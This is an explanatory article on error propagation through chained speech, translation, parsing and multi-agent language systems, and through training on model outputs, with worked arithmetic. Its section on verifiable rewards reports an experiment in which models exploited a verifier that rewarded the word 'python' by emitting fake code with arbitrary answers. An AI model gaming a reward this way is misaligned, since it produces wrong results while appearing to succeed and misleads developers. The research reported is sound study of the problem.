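# How errors and biases pass between chained language-processing models and into models trained on their outputs

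## Two routes by which one model's mistake reaches another

Software that works with language often contains several machine-learned models. A voice assistant may use one model to turn sound into text and another to answer the question. Each model is a component, meaning a learned part of a larger system with a defined input and output. Components form a pipeline, or chain, when the output of one is the input of the next (speech researchers usually say "cascade"). The earlier component is upstream and the later one is downstream. Error propagation means that a downstream output is wrong because an upstream output was wrong.

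Models also depend on each other through training, which users never see. Developers train many language models on other models' outputs, either example answers to imitate or scores that favour some answers over others. A mistake in these outputs alters the new model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A mistake can therefore pass forward through a chain while the system runs, or enter a new model through training. A repair that works on the forward route may have no effect on the training route.

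### A telephone call in three steps

Suppose an English speaker wants a summary of a telephone call in Spanish. A speech recogniser turns the audio into Spanish text, a translator turns that text into English, and a summariser condenses the English into a paragraph. The translator has no access to the audio, and the summariser has no access to the audio or the Spanish text. If the recogniser replaces a word with one that sounds similar, the Spanish sentence may still be grammatical, and even a flawless translation of it will have the wrong meaning.

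Nelson, Wotherspoon and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Conversational Speech Summarization with Large Language Models*, built this chain from existing models and tested it on 100 recorded conversations. They used Whisper to transcribe the speech, NLLB to translate it and a range of large language models (LLMs) to summarise it. Whisper's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript, was between 25 and 32 per cent. To measure how much these errors harmed the translation, they ran NLLB on Whisper's transcripts and also on gold input, meaning human-checked correct input used in place of the upstream model's output. BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation, averaged about 31 on the gold transcripts and about 23 on Whisper's.

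The summaries seemed to degrade far less. Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, were at most a tenth lower for the fully automatic chain than for the human translation. Nelson and colleagues leave open whether the summarisers coped with the errors or the metric missed the damage. One pair of summaries in their paper makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. In the summary of the human translation, a speaker and Estela are fine despite gaining weight, and a joke follows about money and their eating habits. The summary from the automatic chain describes a family with health problems and someone who is "so poor" and possibly "comatose", a word that ROUGE-L counts as just one in a few hundred.

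Min's course slides, *Revisit the NLP Pipeline*, express the errors in a stage's output as the sum of errors caused by faulty input and errors the stage itself introduces. The size of the first term depends on the stage's recovery rate, which is the probability that it produces a correct output from a wrong input. Much of the arithmetic for longer chains also depends on this rate. A summariser can recover by leaving out a garbled sentence or by working out its meaning from the rest of the conversation.

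Short questions give a model less context for recovering from a transcription error. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken factual questions in Telugu, includes a question in which the speech recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar. The question-answering model correctly answered "fungus" when given the correct text, but answered "heat" when given the automatic transcript. Across the benchmark, automatic transcripts led to a worse result on 11.9 per cent of questions and a better one on 4.8 per cent.

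Stronger models have not obviously solved the problem. *VoxSumm* (Jeon, Maltais and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro working directly from audio with a chain in which Gemini summarised a speech recogniser's output and a separate instance of Gemini translated the summary from English into each of 24 languages. On xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the chain scored 0.244 and the direct approach 0.302. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more loosely, the gap was tiny, at 0.688 against 0.691. Jeon and colleagues attribute the loss to error propagation, which is plausible, but they did not run the same chain on gold transcripts, so the comparison cannot separate recognition errors from other differences between the two designs. The speech was also synthetic, and the recogniser would probably make more errors on real telephone audio.

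### Why developers still build chains

A major reason to use a chain, rather than a single model that turns sound into a foreign-language summary, is that a chain can use more of the available training data. Recordings paired with translations are rare, but recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are far more common. A chain can use both of these because each component trains separately. *Overcoming Latency Bottlenecks in On-Device Speech Translation* (2025) identifies this as an advantage for languages with little paired audio.

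Developers can also reuse good components and replace one without rebuilding the rest. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026), which describes an entry in a yearly speech translation competition, gives this flexibility as one reason for choosing a chain. Another is that chains had performed best in the previous year's competition.

People can also read and check the text that passes between the components. *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026) uses a chain to assess recognition and translation separately. The gold-input test of the Spanish calls also needs an intermediate transcript, because the test works by replacing it.

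The evidence on quality is mixed. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) found that chains were the most reliable overall, although the best LLMs with built-in speech input matched or beat them in several settings. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for Nigerian languages, found that both single speech translation models and audio LLMs did better than chains. Anyone choosing between the designs probably has to test them on the languages in question.

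### How a score becomes a habit

In the training route, the mistake reaches the second model through changes to its weights rather than through text it reads. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates one or more answers, called rollouts, to a prompt. A scorer gives each rollout a numerical reward. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

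The scorer is often a model too. A reward model is trained on preference judgments and outputs a numerical score. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer as correct or incorrect. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare answers. In each case, the algorithm works only with the score, which is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality the developers want.

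Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes earlier and uses no scorer, trains the model to reproduce example answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the source of these examples has changed. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek R1 used about 800,000 after filtering, largely from an earlier stage of its own training. If a model-written example contains an error that the filter misses, the new model is trained to imitate that error.

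The Spanish telephone study contains a small example of this. Nelson and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on summaries that GPT-4 had written from human translations. This raised Mistral's ROUGE-L score on the fully automatic chain from 23.1 to 32.7, level with GPT-4. But the reference summaries in the test also came from GPT-4. If GPT-4 regularly leaves something out, Mistral may well have learned to omit it too, and the test would score that omission as correct.

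In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model trains on their choices, and the policy then trains against the reward model. Lambert gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and rollouts. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π_ref, usually the same model before reinforcement learning began. The setting β controls how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. With enough training against it, a policy can reach overoptimisation, where the reward model's score still rises while the true reward falls. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the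 reward model's mistakes, but it does not correct them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, and for a program, it runs a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the simple example of a verifier that compares strings of characters and so may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, although they are equal.

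It is worth following that mistake into the weights. Many RLVR systems use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that samples several rollouts for one problem and compares each reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the answer key has "1/2" and the policy produces four answers.

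| Answer | Correct reward | Resulting advantage | Reward from string comparison | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the faulty verifier, the correct answer "0.5" gets the same downward push as the wrong answer "2", and "1/2" gets a stronger upward push than it would under correct marking. If the same thing happens on many problems, the policy will tend towards fractions, even though nobody intended the reward to favour them.

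### Where the mistake is afterwards

On the forward route, a mistake affects only the outputs that depend on it and does not change the components themselves. A developer who repairs the recogniser and runs the Spanish call again will get a summary without the recognition error, provided that nobody kept the old transcript and no later component had been adjusted to the recogniser's old faults.

Training changes the model itself. Gupta and Joshi write that verifier errors "become part of the policy behavior". The preference for fractions remains after training ends, even if the developers switch the verifier off. It can also appear on prompts for which no verifier ever marked an answer, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers.

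A model trained with a flawed verifier may learn a habit broader than the flaw that caused it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a verifier for arithmetic problems accept any answer that contained the word "python". A model could have earned the reward by adding that word to its usual working. Instead, the models began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

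Repairing the verifier at that point would improve the next training run but wouldn't change the existing weights. Experiments would have to show how much further training with a good verifier is needed to remove the habit, and the amount probably differs from one habit to another.

The two routes can also combine. If a developer saves a chain's summaries and later fine-tunes a new model on them, that model can learn to imitate a recognition error from one telephone call. One bad example among a million, or one wrong mark among thousands, will usually make little difference, but errors that all lean in the same direction are more likely to cause problems.

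### Random and systematic errors, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Suppose a bank's speech recogniser gets the account number wrong in 50 of every 1,000 calls. If the errors are random, they can affect any caller, and a customer who rings again has a 95 per cent chance of success. If they are systematic, all 50 may fall on the 50 callers who speak a particular dialect, and ringing again will not help them. Systematic bias is error that goes in the same direction for a kind of input or a group of people, so it does not average out. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, found that most of the recogniser's word substitutions came from systematic confusions between sounds.

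Egashira and colleagues define this distinction precisely for verifiers. An error is random if, given whether the answer is actually correct, the chance that the verifier misjudges it does not depend on the question or the answer's content. It is systematic if the chance does depend on them, as with the word "python". Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic ones can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error. A measurement taken before training may therefore not reflect the verifier's accuracy later on.

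A verifier's errors also differ in direction. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. If the verifier rejects 6 of the right ones, its false-negative rate is 6/60, or 10 per cent. If it accepts 10 of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent. The total of 16 errors in 100 answers doesn't show that the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

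The direction of error can differ sharply between verifiers on the same task. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4 per cent and no false positives. An LLM verifier had a false-negative rate of 16.2 per cent and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers. A policy trained against the rule-based checker sometimes gets no reward for a correct answer, while one trained against the LLM verifier would, at least initially, get full reward for about a third of its wrong answers.

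## The arithmetic of errors in a chain

### The product rule

If a chain has n stages and each is correct with probability p, a simple estimate of the chance that the final output is correct is

P(correct) = pⁿ

A chain of five stages, each right 95 per cent of the time, is right 77.4 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With twenty such stages, it is right only 35.8 per cent of the time.

The rule assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that no stage recovers from an earlier mistake, and that the final output needs every stage to be right. Independence is a fairly pessimistic assumption. The chain is right 95 per cent of the time if all five stages fail on the same 5 per cent of inputs (perhaps long, rambling calls), and 75 per cent of the time if each fails on a different 5 per cent, which is only slightly worse than the rule's estimate. Some stages also matter less than others.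 Speech translation chains often include a model that adds punctuation, for example, and a missing comma usually doesn't make a summary wrong.

Long multiplication fits the assumptions better. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of language models on multi-step problems, applies the rule to a model that multiplies a number by each digit of another and then adds the partial products. Even if the model adds perfectly, one wrong partial product will almost always make the total wrong. If errors in the partial products are independent, the chance of a correct total approaches zero as the second number gets longer.

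### LeCun's argument against word-by-word generation

An autoregressive language model, which writes one token at a time, also forms a chain, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, used the product rule to argue that such models are "doomed". He let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. He described this problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

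Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates how fast the chance of a fully correct answer falls as the answer gets longer. If the error rate per token, e, is 1 per cent, the chance halves about every 70 tokens, and if e is 0.1 per cent, it halves about every 700. At the lower rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text, would be fully correct about 14 per cent of the time.

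Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether e is constant, whether errors are independent and whether they are unrecoverable. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded to the interviewer Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence was a strong assumption. Fridman replied by asking whether the process might correct itself.

Some of the disagreement is about what e means. LeCun's definition counts only errors that rule out a correct answer, so recovery is impossible by definition. If e is the chance that a token rules out a correct answer, given that one was still possible before it, the formula doesn't require errors to be independent. It does require e to be constant. If e were instead 1 per cent divided by the square of the token's position, the chance of a correct answer would stay above 98 per cent, however long the answer. If e counts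 every error, including those the model could still correct, it is easier to measure, but the formula doesn't account for the errors that models correct.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the single error rate. They argue that most tokens follow easily from grammar and the preceding text, while a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk. Their formula has a separate rate for each kind:

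P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the error rate of the other tokens. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the answer has about 1 chance in 23,000 of being fully correct. If only 90 of the tokens can go wrong, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of a fully correct answer is about 40 per cent.

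The figure of 90 comes from a measurement cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, in which about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. But if key tokens remain a fixed share of the text, reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. At 10,000 tokens there would be 900 of them, and the chance of a fully correct answer would be about 1 in 8,500. Reliability can level off only if k stops growing as the answer gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

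They also point out that multi-page outputs hold together and that models often correct themselves partway through. This is good evidence against a 1 per cent chance of unrecoverable error at each token, but it doesn't rule out a lower constant rate. At 0.01 per cent, an answer could run to about 7,000 tokens before its chance of being correct halved. The same calculation weakens LeCun's claim that the problem is unfixable, because dividing the error rate e by ten allows answers about ten times as long at the same reliability, with no redesign.

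Miranda proposes an experiment to decide between the two pictures but reports no results. It would compare LeCun's curve with a model that allows recovery, using systems in which a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, rejects a bad step and the language model tries again.

### Recovery puts a ceiling on the error rate

A model with recovery needs only two states, right and wrong. Let x be the share of cases in which the chain is wrong after some stage. The next stage turns a right input into a wrong output with probability a, the fresh error rate. It turns a wrong input into a right output with probability r, the recovery rate. The wrong outputs after that stage therefore consist of

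- a(1 − x), from cases that were right and have just gone wrong
- (1 − r)x, from cases that were wrong and have stayed wrong

Adding these gives

next x = a + (1 − a − r)x

The error rate stops changing when the next x equals the present one, which happens at x = a/(a + r). If the chain starts with a correct input and a + r is less than 1, the error rate climbs towards this ceiling without crossing it. After n stages it is

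xₙ = a/(a + r) · [1 − (1 − a − r)ⁿ]

With a = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the ceiling on the error rate is 20 per cent. At that level, 80 of every 100 cases are right and 20 are wrong. The next stage gets 4 of the 80 wrong and corrects 4 of the 20, so the number of errors stays at 20. If stages never correct errors (r = 0), nothing offsets the new ones and the ceiling is 100 per cent.

| Stages | Wrong with no recovery (%) | Wrong with r = 0.2 (%) |
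|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 22.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 18.9 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 19.9 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 20 |

Recovery at this rate makes little difference over two or three stages but a large difference over twenty. The product rule may therefore be a fair approximation for a short chain, like the one that summarised Spanish telephone calls, but a poor one for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of a to r, so if both were halved, errors would build up more slowly but approach the same 20 per cent.

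*Faith and Fate* uses the same recursion but concludes that the error rate approaches 100 per cent. The results differ only because of the size of r. In the tasks the paper considers, different inputs nearly always have different correct outputs, so a stage with a wrong input can reach the right output only by luck. If a is 5 per cent and there are 1,000 possible outputs, r would be about 0.005 per cent and the ceiling on the error rate would be 99.9 per cent.

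That seems right for carrying digits in a multiplication, but wrong for a summariser that has a whole conversation as context. It is also wrong for a component that sorts customer messages into "happy" and "unhappy". Stages that map many inputs to one output tend to absorb errors, and many mistranscribed complaints still sound unhappy.

*Faith and Fate* tested GPT-4 in early 2023 with worked examples in its prompt, and the model's accuracy fell to zero as the problems grew more complex. The experiments don't measure r directly, so the decline could come from either a very small r or a fresh error rate that rises with the size of the problem.

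*Planning with Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a rise. It uses the same recursion, but the fresh error rate *a* changes from step to step because irrelevant tokens accumulate in the model's context. In the simplest case, where the model chooses between the correct token and one competitor, the chance of choosing wrongly tends to one half as irrelevant tokens accumulate. Increasing *a* also raises the ceiling. If *a* went from 0.05 to 0.2 while *r* stayed at 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 50 per cent.

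The two-state model also treats all wrong outputs as equally easy to repair. A garbled word may be easier to spot than a fluent false sentence, so some work on hallucinations uses four states.

### When one mistake leads to others

In the cases so far, a wrong input either stayed wrong or was corrected. It can also make further mistakes more likely. Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, explains how.

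Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The first time the car drifts towards the kerb, it is in a position the recordings never covered, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too and may take it even further from the positions in the recordings.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how far a learner that imitates an expert can fall short of the expert's performance. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates their result. If the learner makes errors at rate ε in situations the expert encounters, the shortfall over a task of H steps can be of order εH². Ross and Bagnell also showed that no better bound of this kind holds for plain copying, known as behaviour cloning.

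The square comes from adding up the after-effects. A mistake at step 1 can spoil all H steps, a mistake at step 2 can spoil H − 1, and so on. The total is

ε · [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε · H(H + 1)/2

If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be εH.

The two-state model gives the same pattern when r is zero. With a fresh error rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.53 over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. This growth must eventually slow, because no more than H steps can be wrong. With some recovery, the error rate levels off and the total then grows roughly in proportion to length. The bound applies to the total over all steps, which matters for a long report in which every sentence counts. If only a chain's last output matters, the relevant number is the error rate at the final stage.

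Training a learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to can help. In DAgger, a method that *RLIF* (2023) describes, the learner acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels. The total error then grows in proportion to H. Language components trained only on gold input have a similar problem, because they first receive upstream mistakes when the system is in use.

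*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that access to the expert brings no improvement in the worst case. The proof uses a constructed task in which a learner that reaches certain states cannot avoid compounding errors. Extra labels presumably help only where the learner can recover from its mistakes.

How quickly errors compound also depends on the kind of task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when states and actions are discrete, the gap between training and execution in behaviour cloning grows at most quadratically with the length of the task, and a different training loss can remove the penalty for length. In continuous control, such as steering, errors can compound exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent it. Choosing tokens is a discrete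 task, so the discrete results are probably the better guide for language models, although they are unlikely to carry over exactly.

Language models have a version of the car's problem, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. During basic training, a model predicts each token from correct preceding text. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

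*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately, and with more confidence, after correct digits than after wrong ones, even though the last digit in these tests does not depend on the earlier ones. Part of the harm from an error therefore came simply from its presence in the context. The difference in confidence also suggests that the models internally distinguished right digits from wrong ones, even though they could not produce the whole answer correctly.

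A simple formula describes this kind of growth. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) assumes that each step's failure rate equals a base rate q plus a coefficient c times the sum of all earlier failure rates. At step t, the failure rate is then

q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q at 1 per cent and c at 0.05, the formula gives 2.5 per cent at step 20 and 11 per cent at step 50. At step 96 the result passes 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the formula can only describe the early part of a run. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and doesn't fit q or c to data.

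*Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) makes an even stronger assumption, that the chance of a correct reasoning step falls exponentially with its position, even if the previous step was right. It bases this on how quickly a measure of shared information declined with reasoning length, not on counts of wrong steps, so the curve is weak evidence about how fast errors accumulate.

### How much of a mistake survives translation

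Researchers can measure how one stage affects the next by damaging the first stage's output and keeping the second stage fixed. Tokarchuk, Rosendahl and colleagues did this in *Integrated Training for Sequence-to-Sequence Models Using Non-Autoregressive Transformer* (2021) for pivot translation, which goes through an intermediate language. Their chain translated French into English and then into German.

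They tested it on 3,000 sentences that had human versions in all three languages. To weaken the first translator, they replaced random characters in its English output, used a less trained version of the model, or made it choose the most likely word at each step without keeping alternatives. They then scored the English and the German against the human versions with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, usually up to four words long, and penalises translations that are too short.

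A loss of 1.0 BLEU in the English cost only about 0.5 BLEU in the German. The second translator roughly halved the damage.

It also reduced improvements. Tokarchuk and colleagues had the French–English model produce ten candidate translations of each sentence and passed on the one closest to the human translation, which a real system wouldn't have. This raised the English score by 6.2 BLEU but the German score by only 1.4, or about 0.2 points for each point gained in English. Some of the English gain probably came from candidates that matched the human translator's wording more closely without being more accurate, which may have left the German translations much the same.

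If every later stage also halved the loss it received, a loss of 1 point at one stage would become 0.5, then 0.25, and the total from a long chain would never exceed twice the loss added by a single stage. If each stage instead increased the loss it received by just 10%, a loss of 1 point would become about 2.6 after ten further stages. The total loss therefore depends heavily on the size of the multiplier, especially whether it is above or below 1. These figures are only an extrapolation from a two-stage experiment, and BLEU points in different languages are not quite the same unit.

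### Predicting the spread through a system of agents

A chain of LLM agents, each an LLM with its own role and instructions, is harder to describe with one multiplier, because an agent may turn one kind of error into another and several agents may receive the same message. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number with a matrix for each agent, in a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

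1. Run the system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted, and keep everything else the same. The normal run is only a point of comparison and need not give the right answer.
2. Use an LLM to score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. There are four scores, each from 0 to 1, for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.
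3. Fit two matrices for each agent from many such pairs. One estimates how changes in earlier agents' messages and in the inserted material alter the agent's input. The other, the response matrix, estimates how a change in the input alters the agent's output.
4. On new questions, measure only the change at the point where the error enters. Then apply the fitted matrices agent by agent, using each predicted output as part of the next agent's input.

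Take an invented agent whose response matrix has 0.6 for factual errors in and factual errors out, and 0.2 for factual errors in and hallucination out. If its input changes by 0.5 on the factual scale alone, REPA predicts a change of 0.3 in factual errors and 0.1 in hallucination. Along a simple chain, this amounts to multiplying the matrices in order:

predicted final change = M₃A₃ · M₂A₂ · M₁A₁ · z

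Here z is the measured change at the start, A is an agent's input matrix and M is its response matrix. When an error can reach the final agent by several paths, REPA adds the contributions from each path. If agents send work back for revision, REPA treats each round as a separate set of agents.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a sequence, a debate and a vote. They used it to rank experimental conditions by how strongly the inserted error would change the final output. The average rank correlation with the measured changes was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A direct regression, which fitted one matrix from the inserted error to the final output without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

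The comparison probably overstates the advantage of modelling each agent. The direct regression pooled cases where the error went to a single agent with cases where it went to all agents that read the shared input, and it had no information to distinguish them. REPA had information about where the error entered, and a regression with the same information might have closed some of the gap.

REPA was also much better at ranking than at predicting the amount of change. Its average absolute error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on the three models, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct regression. In a wider test over ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because they depend on an LLM's scores. Yu and colleagues checked how well candidate scorers agreed with other models, but note that this does not validate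 the scores used in the main prediction results.

REPA predicts changes in content, not the probability that the system fails. A large change in wording may leave the final answer correct, while a change of one digit can make it wrong. The method also has no term for errors that arise without an inserted disturbance, so it estimates how a mistake passes through the chain but not the two-state model's fresh error rate a.

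The same experiments separately measured the accuracy of final answers, which depended heavily on where the error entered. Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received the error. The product rule assumes that errors are independent, which doesn't hold for a shared error because one false statement can mislead many agents at once. The largest of the three models was the most accurate on clean inputs in every arrangement, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained an error.

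## Classical language pipelines: measured damage and remedies

Researchers were building language pipelines long before LLMs existed. In a typical one, the first model tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the second worked out the grammar of the sentence, and the third used the grammar to identify who did what. Linguists had labeled thousands of sentences with the correct answers for each stage, so researchers could measure how much one stage's errors reduced the accuracy of the next.

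### Gold input against predicted input

The standard measurement is the gold-input test used on the Spanish telephone calls. It compares a component's score on gold input with its score on the upstream model's predictions.

A semantic role labeller, for example, takes a sentence and a verb, finds the phrases that go with the verb and labels their roles. In "The bank sold the building in March", the bank is the agent, the building is the patient (the thing acted on) and "in March" is the time. The labeller usually starts from a parse, a tree that shows how the words group into phrases.

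Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, cite a role labeller by Kristina Toutanova whose F-measure fell from 91.2 with gold parses to 80.0 with automatic ones. The F-measure combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The labeller's shortfall from a perfect score of 100 therefore rose from 8.8 points to 20, and the parser's errors account for more than half of the 20. If the parser groups the words wrongly, the phrase that fills a role may be missing from the tree, which leaves the labeller with no correct option.

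The gap of 11.2 points is roughly the most that a better parser could add to this labeller's score. Part of the gap may arise because an automatic parse contains less correct information than a gold one, and part because the labeller handles poorly the kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data. A third run, without any upstream information, helps to separate these causes.

### When a wrong input is worse than none

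In *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, Shimoji (2026) ran this three-way test on Irabu, an endangered Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. The pipeline splits words into morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts), tags each morpheme with its part of speech, and then adds a gloss, a short label for its grammatical function, such as "past tense". Shimoji trained it on about 47 minutes of annotated speech.

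On 405 test morphemes, glossing accuracy was 93.7 per cent with gold tags, 89.7 per cent with predicted tags and 89.3 per cent with no tags. The tagger seemed to contribute almost nothing, although it had tagged 371 of the 405 morphemes correctly. Shimoji found the reason by scoring the correctly and incorrectly tagged morphemes separately.

| Morphemes | Gold tag (%) | Predicted tag (%) | No tag (%) |
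|---|---|---|---|
| 371 that the tagger got right | 96.3 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| 34 that the tagger got wrong | 65.3 | 21.8 | 49.4 |

With a wrong tag, the glossing model was less than half as accurate as with no tag. Correct tags raised accuracy by about 3 points on 92 per cent of the morphemes, or 2.7 points overall. Wrong tags lowered it by about 28 points on the other 8 per cent, or 2.3 points overall, so the net gain was only 0.4 points.

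The morpheme *ga*, which has six possible glosses in the corpus, shows how a wrong tag can produce a wrong gloss. When *ga* is tagged as a focus particle, which marks emphasis, its gloss is "focus" in all 28 cases. When it is tagged as a case particle, its gloss depends on the next word, and before a verb it always marks the subject. These rules are very reliable when the tags are right. But in a test sentence meaning "How did it wind up, I wonder", the tagger labelled a focus *ga* as a case particle, and a model that applies the rules will then wrongly give it a case gloss.

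Shimoji attributes the harm to training the glossing model only on gold tags, which gave it no chance to learn that a tag can be wrong. This explanation is convincing, but Shimoji did not retrain the model on predicted tags to confirm it, and 34 morphemes are a small sample. The morphemes were also difficult, since the model scored only 65.3 per cent on them even with gold tags.

To find out how accurate a tagger must be, Shimoji replaced some gold tags with wrong ones, chosen at random according to the real tagger's usual confusions. The tags improved glossing until about 14 per cent were wrong. The real tagger was wrong on about 12 per cent of morphemes and raised glossing accuracy by 0.4 points. At that error rate, linear interpolation between the simulated results gives a gain of about 0.6 points. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, though Shimoji may well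 be right to suggest that real errors do more harm because they cluster on difficult words.

### Where errors begin and how many others they cause

A gold-input test measures the total damage at the boundary between two components. It doesn't show how many separate mistakes caused that damage, or whether some of those mistakes led to others.

Lê and Fokkens (2017), in *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, counted such knock-on errors inside a single component, a dependency parser, which links each word to the word it depends on. Their parser was greedy, meaning it read the sentence from left to right, made one decision at a time and never went back. In a sentence containing "waves hit stocks themselves on the Big Board", it finished with "stocks" too early, so it could no longer link "themselves" to "stocks", and it later wrongly linked "on" to "themselves".

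To identify knock-on errors, Lê and Fokkens corrected one wrong decision, let the parser continue from there, and repeated this until the parse was right. If a sentence had three wrong decisions but needed only two corrections, they counted one error as propagated. Of the 5,177 wrong decisions in the test set, 1,399 (27 per cent) were propagated. The count leaves out 411 new mistakes that corrections led to. The figure covers decisions within a single parser, so it does not estimate how many errors pass from one component to another.

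Some kinds of mistake cause far more knock-on errors than others. In *Identifying Cascading Errors using Constraints in Dependency Parsing*, Ng and Curran (2015) forced a parser to get one kind of link right and let it choose the rest. This method is related to the substitution tests that developers use to find a faulty component. Forcing correct links for prepositional phrases, such as "in March", raised accuracy by 1.7 points, of which 1.4 came from the forced links themselves. Forcing correct links for punctuation raised it by 1.8 points, of which 1.7 came from other words. The accuracy score excluded most punctuation, so a developer relying on it alone would have had little reason to work on punctuation errors.

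Errors at the start of a chain can be impossible to repair later. Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, built a chain that decides in turn whether a tweet is offensive, whether the offence has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else. If the first model labels an offensive tweet as harmless, the other two never run on it. The chain labelled 71.7 per cent of 1,321 tweets entirely correctly, and Ren and colleagues report that 19.6 per cent of the errors began at the first model.

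That share is probably far too low. It would mean the first model made only about 73 mistakes, which would put its macro-F1 (the average of its F-measures for offensive and harmless tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1) above 0.93. Ren and colleagues report about 0.77 on the same tweets, which fits about 260 mistakes, or 19.6 per cent of all the tweets. If the figure is a share of all tweets rather than of errors, about 69 per cent of the chain's errors began at the first model, and improving that model should be the priority.

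### Passing on more than one answer

The simplest pipelines pass on only each stage's most likely output. If the parser gives one tree a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, the role labeller receives only the first tree, with no sign that the choice was close.

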